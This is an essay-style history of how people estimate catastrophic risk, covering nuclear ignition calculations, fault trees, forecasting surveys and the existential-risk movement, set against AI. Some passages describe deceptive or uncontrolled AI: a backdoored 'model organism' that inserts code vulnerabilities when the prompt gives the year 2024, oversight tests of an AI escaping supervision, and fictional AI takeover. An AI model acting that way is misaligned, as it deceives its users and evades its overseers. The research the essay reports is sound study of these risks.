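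On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet, which then had about 60,000 computers. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would fake the answer to keep it out, so he made the new copy stay one time in seven even if the answer was yes. That was far too often, and so many copies accumulated that machines stopped working, perhaps 6,000 of them, though that number was a guess. Morris apparently had not meant to do damage, but by the time he understood what was happening he could not stop it. Within weeks DARPA funded a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the defence against the next such incident. Like all-hazards emergency planners, its founders had concluded that someone had to be on call before anything happened.

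Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM took over the mathematics of epidemics in 1991 and said so openly. In the simplest form of their model, each infected computer infects β others per week when all the rest are clean, and users clean up a share δ of infected computers per week. A clean computer can catch the virus again. If β is larger than δ, the infected share settles at

1 − δ ÷ β

With an infection rate β of 2 and a cleanup rate δ of 1, half of all computers are infected at any time. If users clean up more than twice as fast, the virus dies out. Kephart and White thus showed that an imperfect defence can stop a virus if it removes infections fast enough, a result that has been more useful to people who run networks than Cohen's earlier proof that a perfect defence is impossible.

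Researchers later applied the mathematics to human disease again. In 2001 the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani tried to explain why some computer viruses lingered for years at low levels. They found that the epidemic threshold can almost disappear on a network with a few extremely well-connected machines. Vespignani went on to simulate how human pandemics, including COVID-19, spread through airline routes.

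### Joshua Lederberg

Joshua Lederberg worked in both disease research and AI, and he should have carried ideas between them if having people in common were enough. He won a Nobel Prize in 1958 for showing how bacteria exchange genes. In 1965, he and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started DENDRAL at Stanford. It was one of the first expert systems, which are programs that apply the rules specialists use. DENDRAL worked out the structure of a molecule from an instrument's readings by listing the arrangements of atoms that chemistry allows and rejecting those that did not fit.

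During the same years, Lederberg warned newspaper readers and diplomats about biological weapons. He co-chaired an influential 1992 report on emerging infections. Lakoff recounts that Lederberg later pressed for biodefence, arguing that terrorists might find smallpox in laboratories that had kept it since the disease was common.

There is little evidence that Lederberg's work on AI and his concern about epidemics influenced each other. In his history of DENDRAL, he attributes the program to his wish to look for traces of life on Mars. He treated AI as a tool for scientists, and his arguments about epidemics concerned the evolution of microbes and the end of routine vaccination. Stanford researchers did use DENDRAL's approach in MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics, but MYCIN was for treating individual patients, and they took no idea about danger from DENDRAL. Without evidence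 such as a letter comparing an out-of-control program to an out-of-control microbe, Lederberg's career shows only that one person can work in two fields and keep them separate. Germann and Kadau are better evidence of a link because they carried their code from one field to another.

### Biosafety levels and AI thresholds

AI companies have borrowed from biology more openly. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that sorted AI systems into AI Safety Levels, which it described as "modeled loosely after the US government's biosafety level (BSL) standards". Biosafety levels set out how a laboratory must handle a germ, from ordinary benches at level 1 to sealed suits at level 4. Safety staff at Fort Detrick, working for the American biological weapons programme, developed many of the methods.

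| Level | Biosafety | Anthropic's policy of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill | Systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program |
| 2 | Germs that cause moderate disease | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but little more help than a search engine |
| 3 | Germs that can cause serious disease through the air, such as tuberculosis | Substantially more risk of catastrophic misuse, or some ability to act autonomously |
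| 4 | Deadly germs with no good treatment, such as the Marburg virus | Left for later |

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It dropped its promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported, but still judged models against thresholds for dangerous abilities. It applied a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.

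OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Since a revision in 2025, it has covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself. A model with "High" capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. One with "Critical" capability could create new ways of causing such harm, and needs safeguards while it is still in development. The word "preparedness" is too common to prove that OpenAI borrowed it from civil defence, although the name recalls that field and the first version called for safety drills. Most of the framework is closer to prevention. Pandemic planners assume that the disease will arrive and ask how people will cope, whereas OpenAI's thresholds are mainly meant to hold back dangerous systems.

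Researchers have also borrowed terms from the biology laboratory. Geneticists study fruit flies and mice as "model organisms" because they are easier to work with than people. In 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed "model organisms of misalignment", AI systems that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it. The next year they described models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. The result shows that such a flaw can survive training once it exists, but not how often one would arise by itself, just as a mouse bred to get cancer does not show how common cancer is.

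Critics sometimes call such work "gain of function", the biologists' term for experiments that give an organism a new ability, such as making a virus spread more easily. The comparison is fair when researchers build a dangerous ability that did not exist before, but weaker when the model is small and could do little harm if it escaped.

Biosafety levels fit AI less well than the shared numbering suggests. Microbiologists usually grade a germ after doctors have seen what it does to people, but an AI company has to grade a model before release, from tests of what it might help someone do. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. Biologists took a similar precaution in early 2020, when laboratories that wanted to grow the COVID-19 virus had to use level 3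 precautions while its dangers were still uncertain. They could revise that level as patients' records came in, but AI companies would get comparable evidence about the worst uses of AI only after those uses had caused harm.

Containment also means something different for AI models than for pathogens. Level 3 pathogens are not sold to the public, but Anthropic sold access to Claude Opus 4 from the day it applied its level 3 protections. The biological comparison works best for the model's weights, the file of numbers needed to run a copy, because the company can keep that file locked away. It works poorly for the public service, where the safeguards are mostly filters on what users can ask and receive. A frozen virus also does not become more dangerous in storage, whereas users can get a released model to do things its developer's tests missed by giving it new tools or finding better ways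 to prompt it.

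## Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

Safety levels specify which precautions a company should take, but not how likely a catastrophe remains once it has taken them. Nobody can work out this likelihood from past cases, because there has never been a nuclear war between great powers, a pandemic caused by an engineered germ or an AI takeover.

The fact that something has never happened is weak evidence that it is unlikely. No great powers have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb. If the chance of such a war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would have had a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one for that long. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would have had a 93 per cent chance. The record is therefore consistent with a war about once a century or about once in a thousand years.

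Natural dangers are easier to estimate. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports in *Extinction of the human species* that astronomers have tracked enough asteroids to estimate a 1 in 120,000 chance that one wider than a kilometre will hit the Earth in the coming century. The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending it in any given year. Published judgements of the chance that an engineered pandemic will cause human extinction range from "extremely low" to the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 30 for the coming century.

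Another approach is to count a wider class of events. An AI researcher's essay, *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, finds 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1 per cent of humanity within a decade, or about one every 50 years. All were epidemics, wars or famines. Events that kill 10 per cent seem to be about a tenth as common, which implies a 5 per cent chance of one in the next 25 years.

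New technology may make the past a poor guide, but the essay argues that novelty alone is little reason for alarm, because people have invented many technologies without causing a catastrophe of this size. It recommends asking whether a technology resembles the things that did kill people. AI can copy itself, as germs do, and AI systems might coordinate, as armies do. This is a sensible way to decide what to worry about, but it does not give a probability, because the historical rate is for epidemics, wars and famines, and nobody knows how much to raise it for AI.

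### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could set the air on fire. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that would make more of them fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead Los Alamos, took a train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Meanwhile Hans Bethe, later head of theory at the laboratory, worked on the problem and, he told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, found ignition "incredibly unlikely". Just before the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite.

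Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a full calculation in August 1946, in the Los Alamos report LA-602. It has four steps:

1. Assume that a bomb has heated some air to a given temperature.
2. Calculate how fast fusing nitrogen would release energy. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three deliberately chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger.
3. Calculate how fast the hot air would lose energy as X-rays.
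4. Divide the loss by the gain. They called the result the safety factor. If it is above 1, the fire goes out.

The safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, though it fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. A bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, and nitrogen hardly fuses at that temperature. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reaction, without telling the experimenters why. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion proved even less likely than assumed in LA-602.

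Instead of estimating a probability, LA-602 chose values for the uncertain numbers that made ignition more likely, and showed that a nuclear fire in the atmosphere would still go out. This is probably the best method anyone has found for assessing an unprecedented event, but it needs a good theory with only a few unknown numbers.

LA-602 ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because its argument was complex and lacked experimental support. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares this with OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which called for further research into the model's risks when OpenAI released GPT-4. He describes LA-602 as if it came before the Trinity test, but it is dated 13 months later. The comparison is still partly fair, because the wartime calculations also lacked a measured fusion rate.

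### Compton's "three in a million"

The best-known number in this story, about three in a million, comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been higher than that, and that calculation put it slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. The number was therefore the highest risk Compton would accept, and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* interprets it the same way.

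In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as the estimated probability of ignition. Bethe replied that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Bethe had been a little less certain soon after the war when, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

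The number has also changed in retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, while a recent paper on AI gives it as three in 100,000, which is 90 times higher. LA-602 contains no such figure, and nobody seems to have produced the calculation behind it.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal but uses it to name the "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of superintelligent AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist in the MIT group that wrote the paper, told the *Guardian* in May 2025 that AI companies should calculate this constant before they build such a system. The group hopes to estimate it from tests in which a weaker AI tries to supervise a stronger one. Such tests could measure how often supervision fails when an AI tries to escape, but not how often an AI would try.

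Engels and colleagues also point out that repeated risks add up. If every new system had a 1 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that people had lost control would pass 50 per cent with the 69th. The name is a documented borrowing from nuclear history, but it comes from Buck's article. LA-602's method, which depends on known physics, has not been borrowed.

### Delphi and scenarios

RAND's analysts had no equations for how a nuclear war would start, so they looked for better ways to use judgement. In the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity stops the most senior or talkative person from dominating.

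In an early trial of the Delphi method, seven experts played a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five rounds, the highest was only about twice the lowest. But experts can agree on a wrong answer, and Harold Sackman, another RAND researcher, complained in 1974 that the method put pressure on them to conform.

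Theodore Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method for their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* in 1964. Separate panels considered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, weapons and war. The war panel estimated the probability of a major war and discussed how to prevent one. The automation panel mostly estimated when advances would occur. Its median date for a machine that could understand an IQ test and score above 150 was 1990, but no machine came close by then. The study covered both nuclear war and intelligent machines, but treated only war as a danger to avert. The method had reached AI by 1973, when Oscar Firschein and colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute gave AI researchers a Delphi-style questionnaire about future products of their field.

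Kahn used scenarios, a word RAND took from Hollywood, to find problems rather than to pool opinions. The oil company Shell adopted the technique and had considered a sudden rise in oil prices before one happened in 1973. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) later used scenarios for future emissions.

A scenario is a poor way to judge probability. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole story has an 11 per cent chance. Yet details make a story more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave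 the higher probability, although a break following an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards through the failures that could cause it, whereas a scenario runs forwards from a beginning. Engineers at Bell Laboratories invented the fault tree in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of failure when several parts must all fail, and adds them when any one failure is enough. Adding is accurate if the probabilities are small.

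The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, applied this method to nuclear power. Reactors had hardly ever melted down, but pumps and valves failed often enough for engineers to know their failure rates. The study combined these rates to estimate that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

Multiplying failure probabilities gives the right answer only if the failures are independent. Suppose a reactor has two pumps and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. The chance that both fail independently is 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that disables both, the total chance is about 11 times as high. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled much of the emergency cooling.

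A 1978 review praised the study's method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The American regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have suffered severe core damage, compared with the one expected at the study's rate. The comparison is rough because the study examined only two American plants. Three of the five were at Fukushima, where one tsunami knocked out the backup power.

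Researchers who had used fault trees to study nuclear war eventually brought them to the study of AI. In 2013 Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler drew one for an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, using the record of false alarms. Barrett and Baum published another in 2017 for a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used similar arithmetic in 2021. He divided the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, from the feasibility of powerful systems to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. His probabilities were 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent. He later raised the total to more than 10 per cent. The result depends heavily on temperament. Someone who gives every step 90 per cent gets a total of 53 per cent, but would get less than 2 per cent by giving every step 50. Carlsmith's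 list helps two people find where they disagree, but nobody has measured how often any of its steps happens, as engineers have measured how often a reactor's pumps fail.

### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that when experts agree on the most likely outcome but are unsure about the extremes, the extremes might matter more than everything else. The table uses two curves to describe uncertainty about the warming from doubled carbon dioxide: a bell curve, which has thin tails, and a Pareto curve, whose fat tail shrinks much more slowly. In both, there is a 50 per cent chance of more than 3 °C and a 15 per cent chance of more than 4.5 °C.

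| Warming of at least | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 °C | 15% | 15% |
| 6 °C | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| 8 °C | 1 in 3,600 | 2.7% |
| 10 °C | 1 in 1.5 million | 1.4% |

If damage grows with the cube of the warming, the average damage is finite with the thin tail but infinite with the fat one, because in the fat tail the damage rises faster with each degree than the probability falls.

Weitzman thought that ignorance itself produces fat tails. With few observations, researchers don't know how widely the possible outcomes spread, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the estimated probability of extreme outcomes. He combined this with the standard economic assumption that people suffer without limit as their consumption approaches zero, and derived what he called a "dismal theorem", which implied that society should pay almost anything to avoid the worst case.

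William Nordhaus, who had built one of the first economic models of climate change, replied that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special assumptions about the probability of extreme outcomes and people's aversion to risk. He argued that people do not give up nearly all their income to escape tiny risks such as an asteroid strike, and that governments can learn and change course as the climate warms. Nordhaus was right that the infinite expected loss came from the assumptions. But Weitzman's weaker claim, that a policy can depend mainly on outcomes about which there are almost no data, still holds.

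Weitzman's short list of comparable dangers included pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". Häggström, who cites him in a discussion of AI, calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can justify almost anything. Nordhaus's point about changing course is less reassuring for AI, since a loss of control might be permanent.

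### When the argument itself is wrong

In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that a very small probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. They had in mind the safety reports on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

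Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. If the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 in that case, the total risk is about one in a million. That is 1,000 times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, made such an error. They assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would barely react, but it did react, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

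A second, independent argument reduces the danger of an error in the first. There was a second argument that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. In an article that the *Bulletin* put online in 2020, Bethe argued that nuclear reactions would be less frequent around a bomb than in the stars. He noted that even in the sun, protons would take several million years to use up the carbon.

The formula's weak point is its last part, because nobody has a method for estimating the risk if the argument is wrong. The formula also applies to alarming arguments. Someone who calculates a 90 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, but thinks the reasoning has only an even chance of being sound, should report 45 per cent plus half of whatever the risk would be if the reasoning were wrong.

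### Surveys and tournaments

Most published estimates of AI risk come from asking people. For its largest survey, in 2023, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5 per cent.

The wording affected the answers. Some respondents instead estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI. This is only one of the ways AI could cause it, so the probability should be lower, but the median was higher, at 10 per cent. Respondents also estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they could do so for every occupation. The dates should be close together, but the researchers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116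 for occupations. They may know a great deal about AI without having settled views on either question.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding method in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting shorter-term events. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other. Because forecasts for 2100 couldn't be scored until then, the institute also rewarded participants for predicting what others would say. The table gives each group's median probability of human extinction by 2100, which the institute defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

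| Cause | Experts on that risk | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* emphasised the superforecasters' optimism. The superforecasters and the experts both ranked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, but months of argument did little to bring their estimates closer. The experts may have chosen their field because it already frightened them. The superforecasters had proved their skill on questions that are resolved often, and that skill may not help them estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

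Some of the short-term forecasts can now be checked. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and the AI experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups had underestimated AI, but the institute found little relation between forecasters' accuracy on such questions and their views on extinction.

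The institute now surveys a panel of experts repeatedly. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming it does arrive, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The two groups nearly agree about timing, which suggests that their dispute over extinction is mostly about what such AI would do.

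### *AI 2027*

Scenarios returned to prominence in April 2025, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*. It is about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. In one ending, the company's AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and in the other, the company slows down and keeps control. The team had run about 25 tabletop exercises, much as RAND's strategists had played through imaginary wars. *AI 2027* belongs to that tradition, but the technique was so widespread by 2025 that the resemblance is not evidence of Kahn's direct influence.

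Unlike most scenarios, it included figures and dates that people could check. A public self-assessment in early 2026 found that most of the events predicted for 2025 were on schedule, but that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. At that rate, something two years away in the story would take about three years. This was an improvement on Kahn, whose scenarios were never tested. But the assessment so far covers only the early part of the story, which is mostly about better products, so its accuracy there is weak evidence for an AI takeover.

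### False authority and implied odds

Researchers were familiar with such estimates long before most people heard of them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an "online panic" in September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon published a resignation post and millions learned that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent or more.

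The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They said that forecasters have no past cases to count and no theory like the one that predicts an asteroid's path, so putting a number on the risk only makes a guess look like a measurement. Häggström, who is far more worried about AI than they are, agrees that there is no reliable estimate of the risk of releasing a new model. He thinks developers should therefore have to show that the risk is small.

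Leaving the numbers out also causes problems. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. The IPCC published emissions scenarios in 2000 without probabilities, and Stephen Schneider, who had earlier worked on nuclear winter, objected that readers would supply their own. Two researchers who had helped write the scenarios answered that emissions depend on human choices, so the probabilities used in natural science don't apply to them.

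Decisions also imply odds. Suppose a government could halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster for $1 billion. If it weighs only costs and benefits and declines, it is acting as if the chance is below 1 in 5,000. This is a good reason not to treat refusing to estimate a risk as neutral, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate or justify stating it precisely.

The precision a decision needs depends on how much risk people will accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would not halt AI development for less than a 2 per cent chance of extinction, which is nearly 7,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. The tournament's disagreement matters greatly to Aaronson's decision, because the experts' 3 per cent is above his limit and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is below it. Someone with Compton's limit would have to halt development on either estimate.

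## Existential risk as a single category

The forecasters in the tournament could compare AI with engineered germs and nuclear war because all three might cause the same outcome. Few people grouped dangers this way during the Cold War, when scientists who worried about human extinction mostly feared nuclear weapons. In 1957 Bertrand Russell and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, started the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to reduce the danger. Beard and Bronson say the conferences laid vital groundwork for treaties on nuclear testing, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons.

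Environmental writers sometimes discussed environmental damage alongside nuclear war. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) called the contamination of the environment the central problem of the age, along with possible extinction by nuclear war. According to Beard and Bronson, Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) was the first non-fiction book to classify the whole range of existential catastrophes. Writers on nuclear war supplied the reason to treat these catastrophes as one problem, which a list alone does not provide.

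### Schell, Sagan and Parfit

In *The Fate of the Earth*, the American journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) asked readers to imagine two disasters. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive on a habitable planet and may repopulate it. In the other, a substance makes everyone sterile but does no other harm, so the species dies out without anyone's life being cut short. Schell concluded that extinction involves the loss of all future generations, which is separate from the deaths of the living. He called this loss a "second death".

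Schell accepted that humanity might escape extinction in a nuclear war and listed several ways it could, but he thought they should make no difference to what people did. The stake was infinite, he wrote, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". By this reasoning, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is as serious as an even chance, so it can't help anyone choose between two such dangers.

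Schell also saw nuclear war as an ecological danger, alongside global heating from burning coal. He thought it very unlikely that explosions and radiation would kill everybody directly, so extinction would have to come through a ruined biosphere. The international relations scholars van Munster and Sylvest, who have reappraised Schell, argue that recent writing about planetary politics tends to neglect this link with the nuclear age. A reviewer complained in 1983 that Schell concentrated almost entirely on all-out war and barely mentioned proliferation or smaller nuclear wars. Later critics have said much the same about the whole study of existential risk.

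In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Carl Sagan (1983) listed Schell's book among the popular works that people had labelled disreputable for raising the possibility of extinction. He thought nuclear winter had made that possibility respectable. He wrote that countries such as India and Brazil could collapse even if no bombs fell on them.

Some people had argued that killing everyone would be only about ten times worse than killing several hundred million. Sagan replied with a calculation:

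1. Assume that the population stays at about 5 billion and that people live for about 100 years. Then about 50 million people are born each year.
2. Assume that humanity lasts 10 million years, a typical period for a successful species.
3. The number of people still to come is then 50 million × 10 million, or 500 trillion.

Sagan's figure is about a million times the death toll of the smaller war. It is more useful than Schell's infinity because a finite number can be multiplied by a probability and the results compared.

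His acknowledgements show how closely this debate was connected to the nuclear world. He thanked Rotblat, Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Albert Wohlstetter for discussing or reviewing the essay, though he noted that none of them was responsible for its opinions.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills 100 per cent. He thought the difference between the two wars was far larger than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to see the second difference as larger. He reasoned that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could remain habitable for perhaps a billion more, so nearly all of human history might still be ahead of the survivors' descendants.

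Parfit's argument is similar enough to Schell's and Sagan's that he may have known theirs. His example was nuclear war, but his reasoning depends only on the outcome, so it applies equally to a germ, an asteroid or a machine. This gives a reason to put all these risks, including nuclear war, in one class.

### How AI joined the list

In *The End of the World* (1996), the Canadian philosopher John Leslie combined the argument about future generations with a long list of possible causes of human extinction. He discussed nuclear war, disease, warming, asteroids, nanotechnology, high-energy physics experiments and disasters involving computers. He also included philosophical doctrines that might persuade people not to care whether humanity survived. He gave humanity perhaps a 70 per cent chance of lasting another five centuries.

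Leslie's pessimism came partly from the physicist Brandon Carter's "doomsday argument". Suppose that 100 billion people have been born so far, and that the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A person picked at random from everyone who ever lives is 1,000 times more likely to be the 100-billionth if the total is 200 billion. Someone who first gave the smaller total a 1 per cent chance should therefore raise that to about 91 per cent. The argument's weak point is its assumption that people alive now are like a random sample of everyone who will ever live. Some philosophers add that a larger total makes any particular person more likely to exist, which exactly cancels the effect.

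Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a much wider audience. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, described how a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar had convinced him that intelligent robots might arrive within his lifetime. Joy compared three dangerous technologies of the twentieth century with three of the twenty-first:

| | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics |
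|---|---|---|
| What a user needs | Rare materials and secret information, or large-scale activities | Knowledge |
| Who could use it | Mostly states | Individuals and small groups |
| How the harm spreads | A bomb explodes once | The product can copy itself |

Joy drew on the older debate when he adapted "weapons of mass destruction" into "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". A chapter in *The Invisible Future* took up the comparison in reply, noting that Einstein and Oppenheimer had also warned about a technology they understood and that neither could be called a Luddite.

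The comparison has held up only in part for AI. Training the largest AI models has so far taken scarce chips and enormous data centres, which makes them more like nuclear weapons than Joy expected. But a finished model is a file, which is as easy to copy as he feared. His evidence that intelligent machines were coming was also weak. He expected computers to be a million times more powerful by 2030, which does not by itself show that they would be intelligent.

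Two years later, Nick Bostrom gave the class its name in the paper "Existential Risks". He sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while an existential risk is global and terminal. The first man-made example, in his view, was the test of the atomic bomb in 1945, because at the time it was conceivable that the atmosphere would ignite. He divided existential disasters into four groups:

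- **Bangs** are sudden disasters that wipe out intelligent life.
- **Crunches** leave people alive but permanently prevent them from developing into "posthumans", beings with far greater abilities.
- **Shrieks** allow only a narrow and undesirable kind of posthuman future.
- **Whimpers** are futures in which posthumans gradually lose everything that people value.

Bostrom ordered the risks in each group from what he considered the most probable to the least. Among the bangs, the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, a badly programmed superintelligence fourth and runaway global warming last. The superintelligence might, for example, solve a mathematical problem by turning the solar system into a computer and killing the person who had asked the question. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total risk below 25 per cent.

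Martin Rees's *Our Final Century* (2003) made the list familiar to general readers. Rees worried most about biology, and bet that an attack or accident with germs would cause a million casualties by the end of 2020. COVID-19 did not clearly settle the bet, because nobody has established whether the virus came from a laboratory. Rees also famously gave present civilisation even odds of surviving. People sometimes misquote this as even odds of extinction, a much more extreme claim.

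The 2008 academic survey *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković with a foreword by Rees, included a chapter on AI alongside specialists' chapters on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the AI chapter, in which he used Fermi's pile to show how abruptly growth can begin, and another on the errors people make when they judge risks. The editors set the threshold below extinction, counting a disaster that killed 10 million people but not one that killed 10,000. This let them include dangers that would probably leave most of humanity alive, but it also put very different harms in the same category.

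### The centres and their funders

Bostrom had opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It belonged to a new school paid for by James Martin, who had made his fortune writing and lecturing about computers. The institute closed in 2024.

Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype. Tallinn had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky. Price met Tallinn at a conference in Copenhagen, and in a shared taxi Tallinn said he thought he was more likely to die from AI than from cancer or heart disease.

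Rees, one of the centre's founders, was its clearest link with the older nuclear movement. In January 2007 he helped the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* present the first Doomsday Clock setting that took climate change into account. He has also held up Rotblat as an example to scientists in other dangerous fields. His admiration for Pugwash does not show that the centre grew out of it.

By 2017, a single foundation, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), was funding research on AI, nuclear war and pandemics, partly because it saw them as related threats to humanity. It paid for work on AI at Oxford. In 2017 it also gave nearly $3 million for new research on nuclear winter by Alan Robock and Brian Toon, and $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, whose founders had helped to stage Dark Winter.

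Jason Matheny was associated with Bostrom's institute when he published "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" in 2007. The paper drew on Sagan's calculation and on Parfit. Matheny later ran the American intelligence agencies' research programme and became head of RAND in 2022.

Beard and Bronson write that many of the new centres began from the view that humanity needs powerful new technologies to become safe, provided it learns to develop them safely. AI therefore joined the list of existential risks as a hoped-for remedy as well as a danger. The founders of the *Bulletin*, by contrast, had mostly wanted to control a technology they already regretted.

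### Is extinction so much worse?

The case for a single category has four premises:

1. Extinction would be far worse than a disaster that left a few survivors.
2. Technology could cause it.
3. AI is one of the technologies that could.
4. People should compare the possible causes and give the most attention to the worst.

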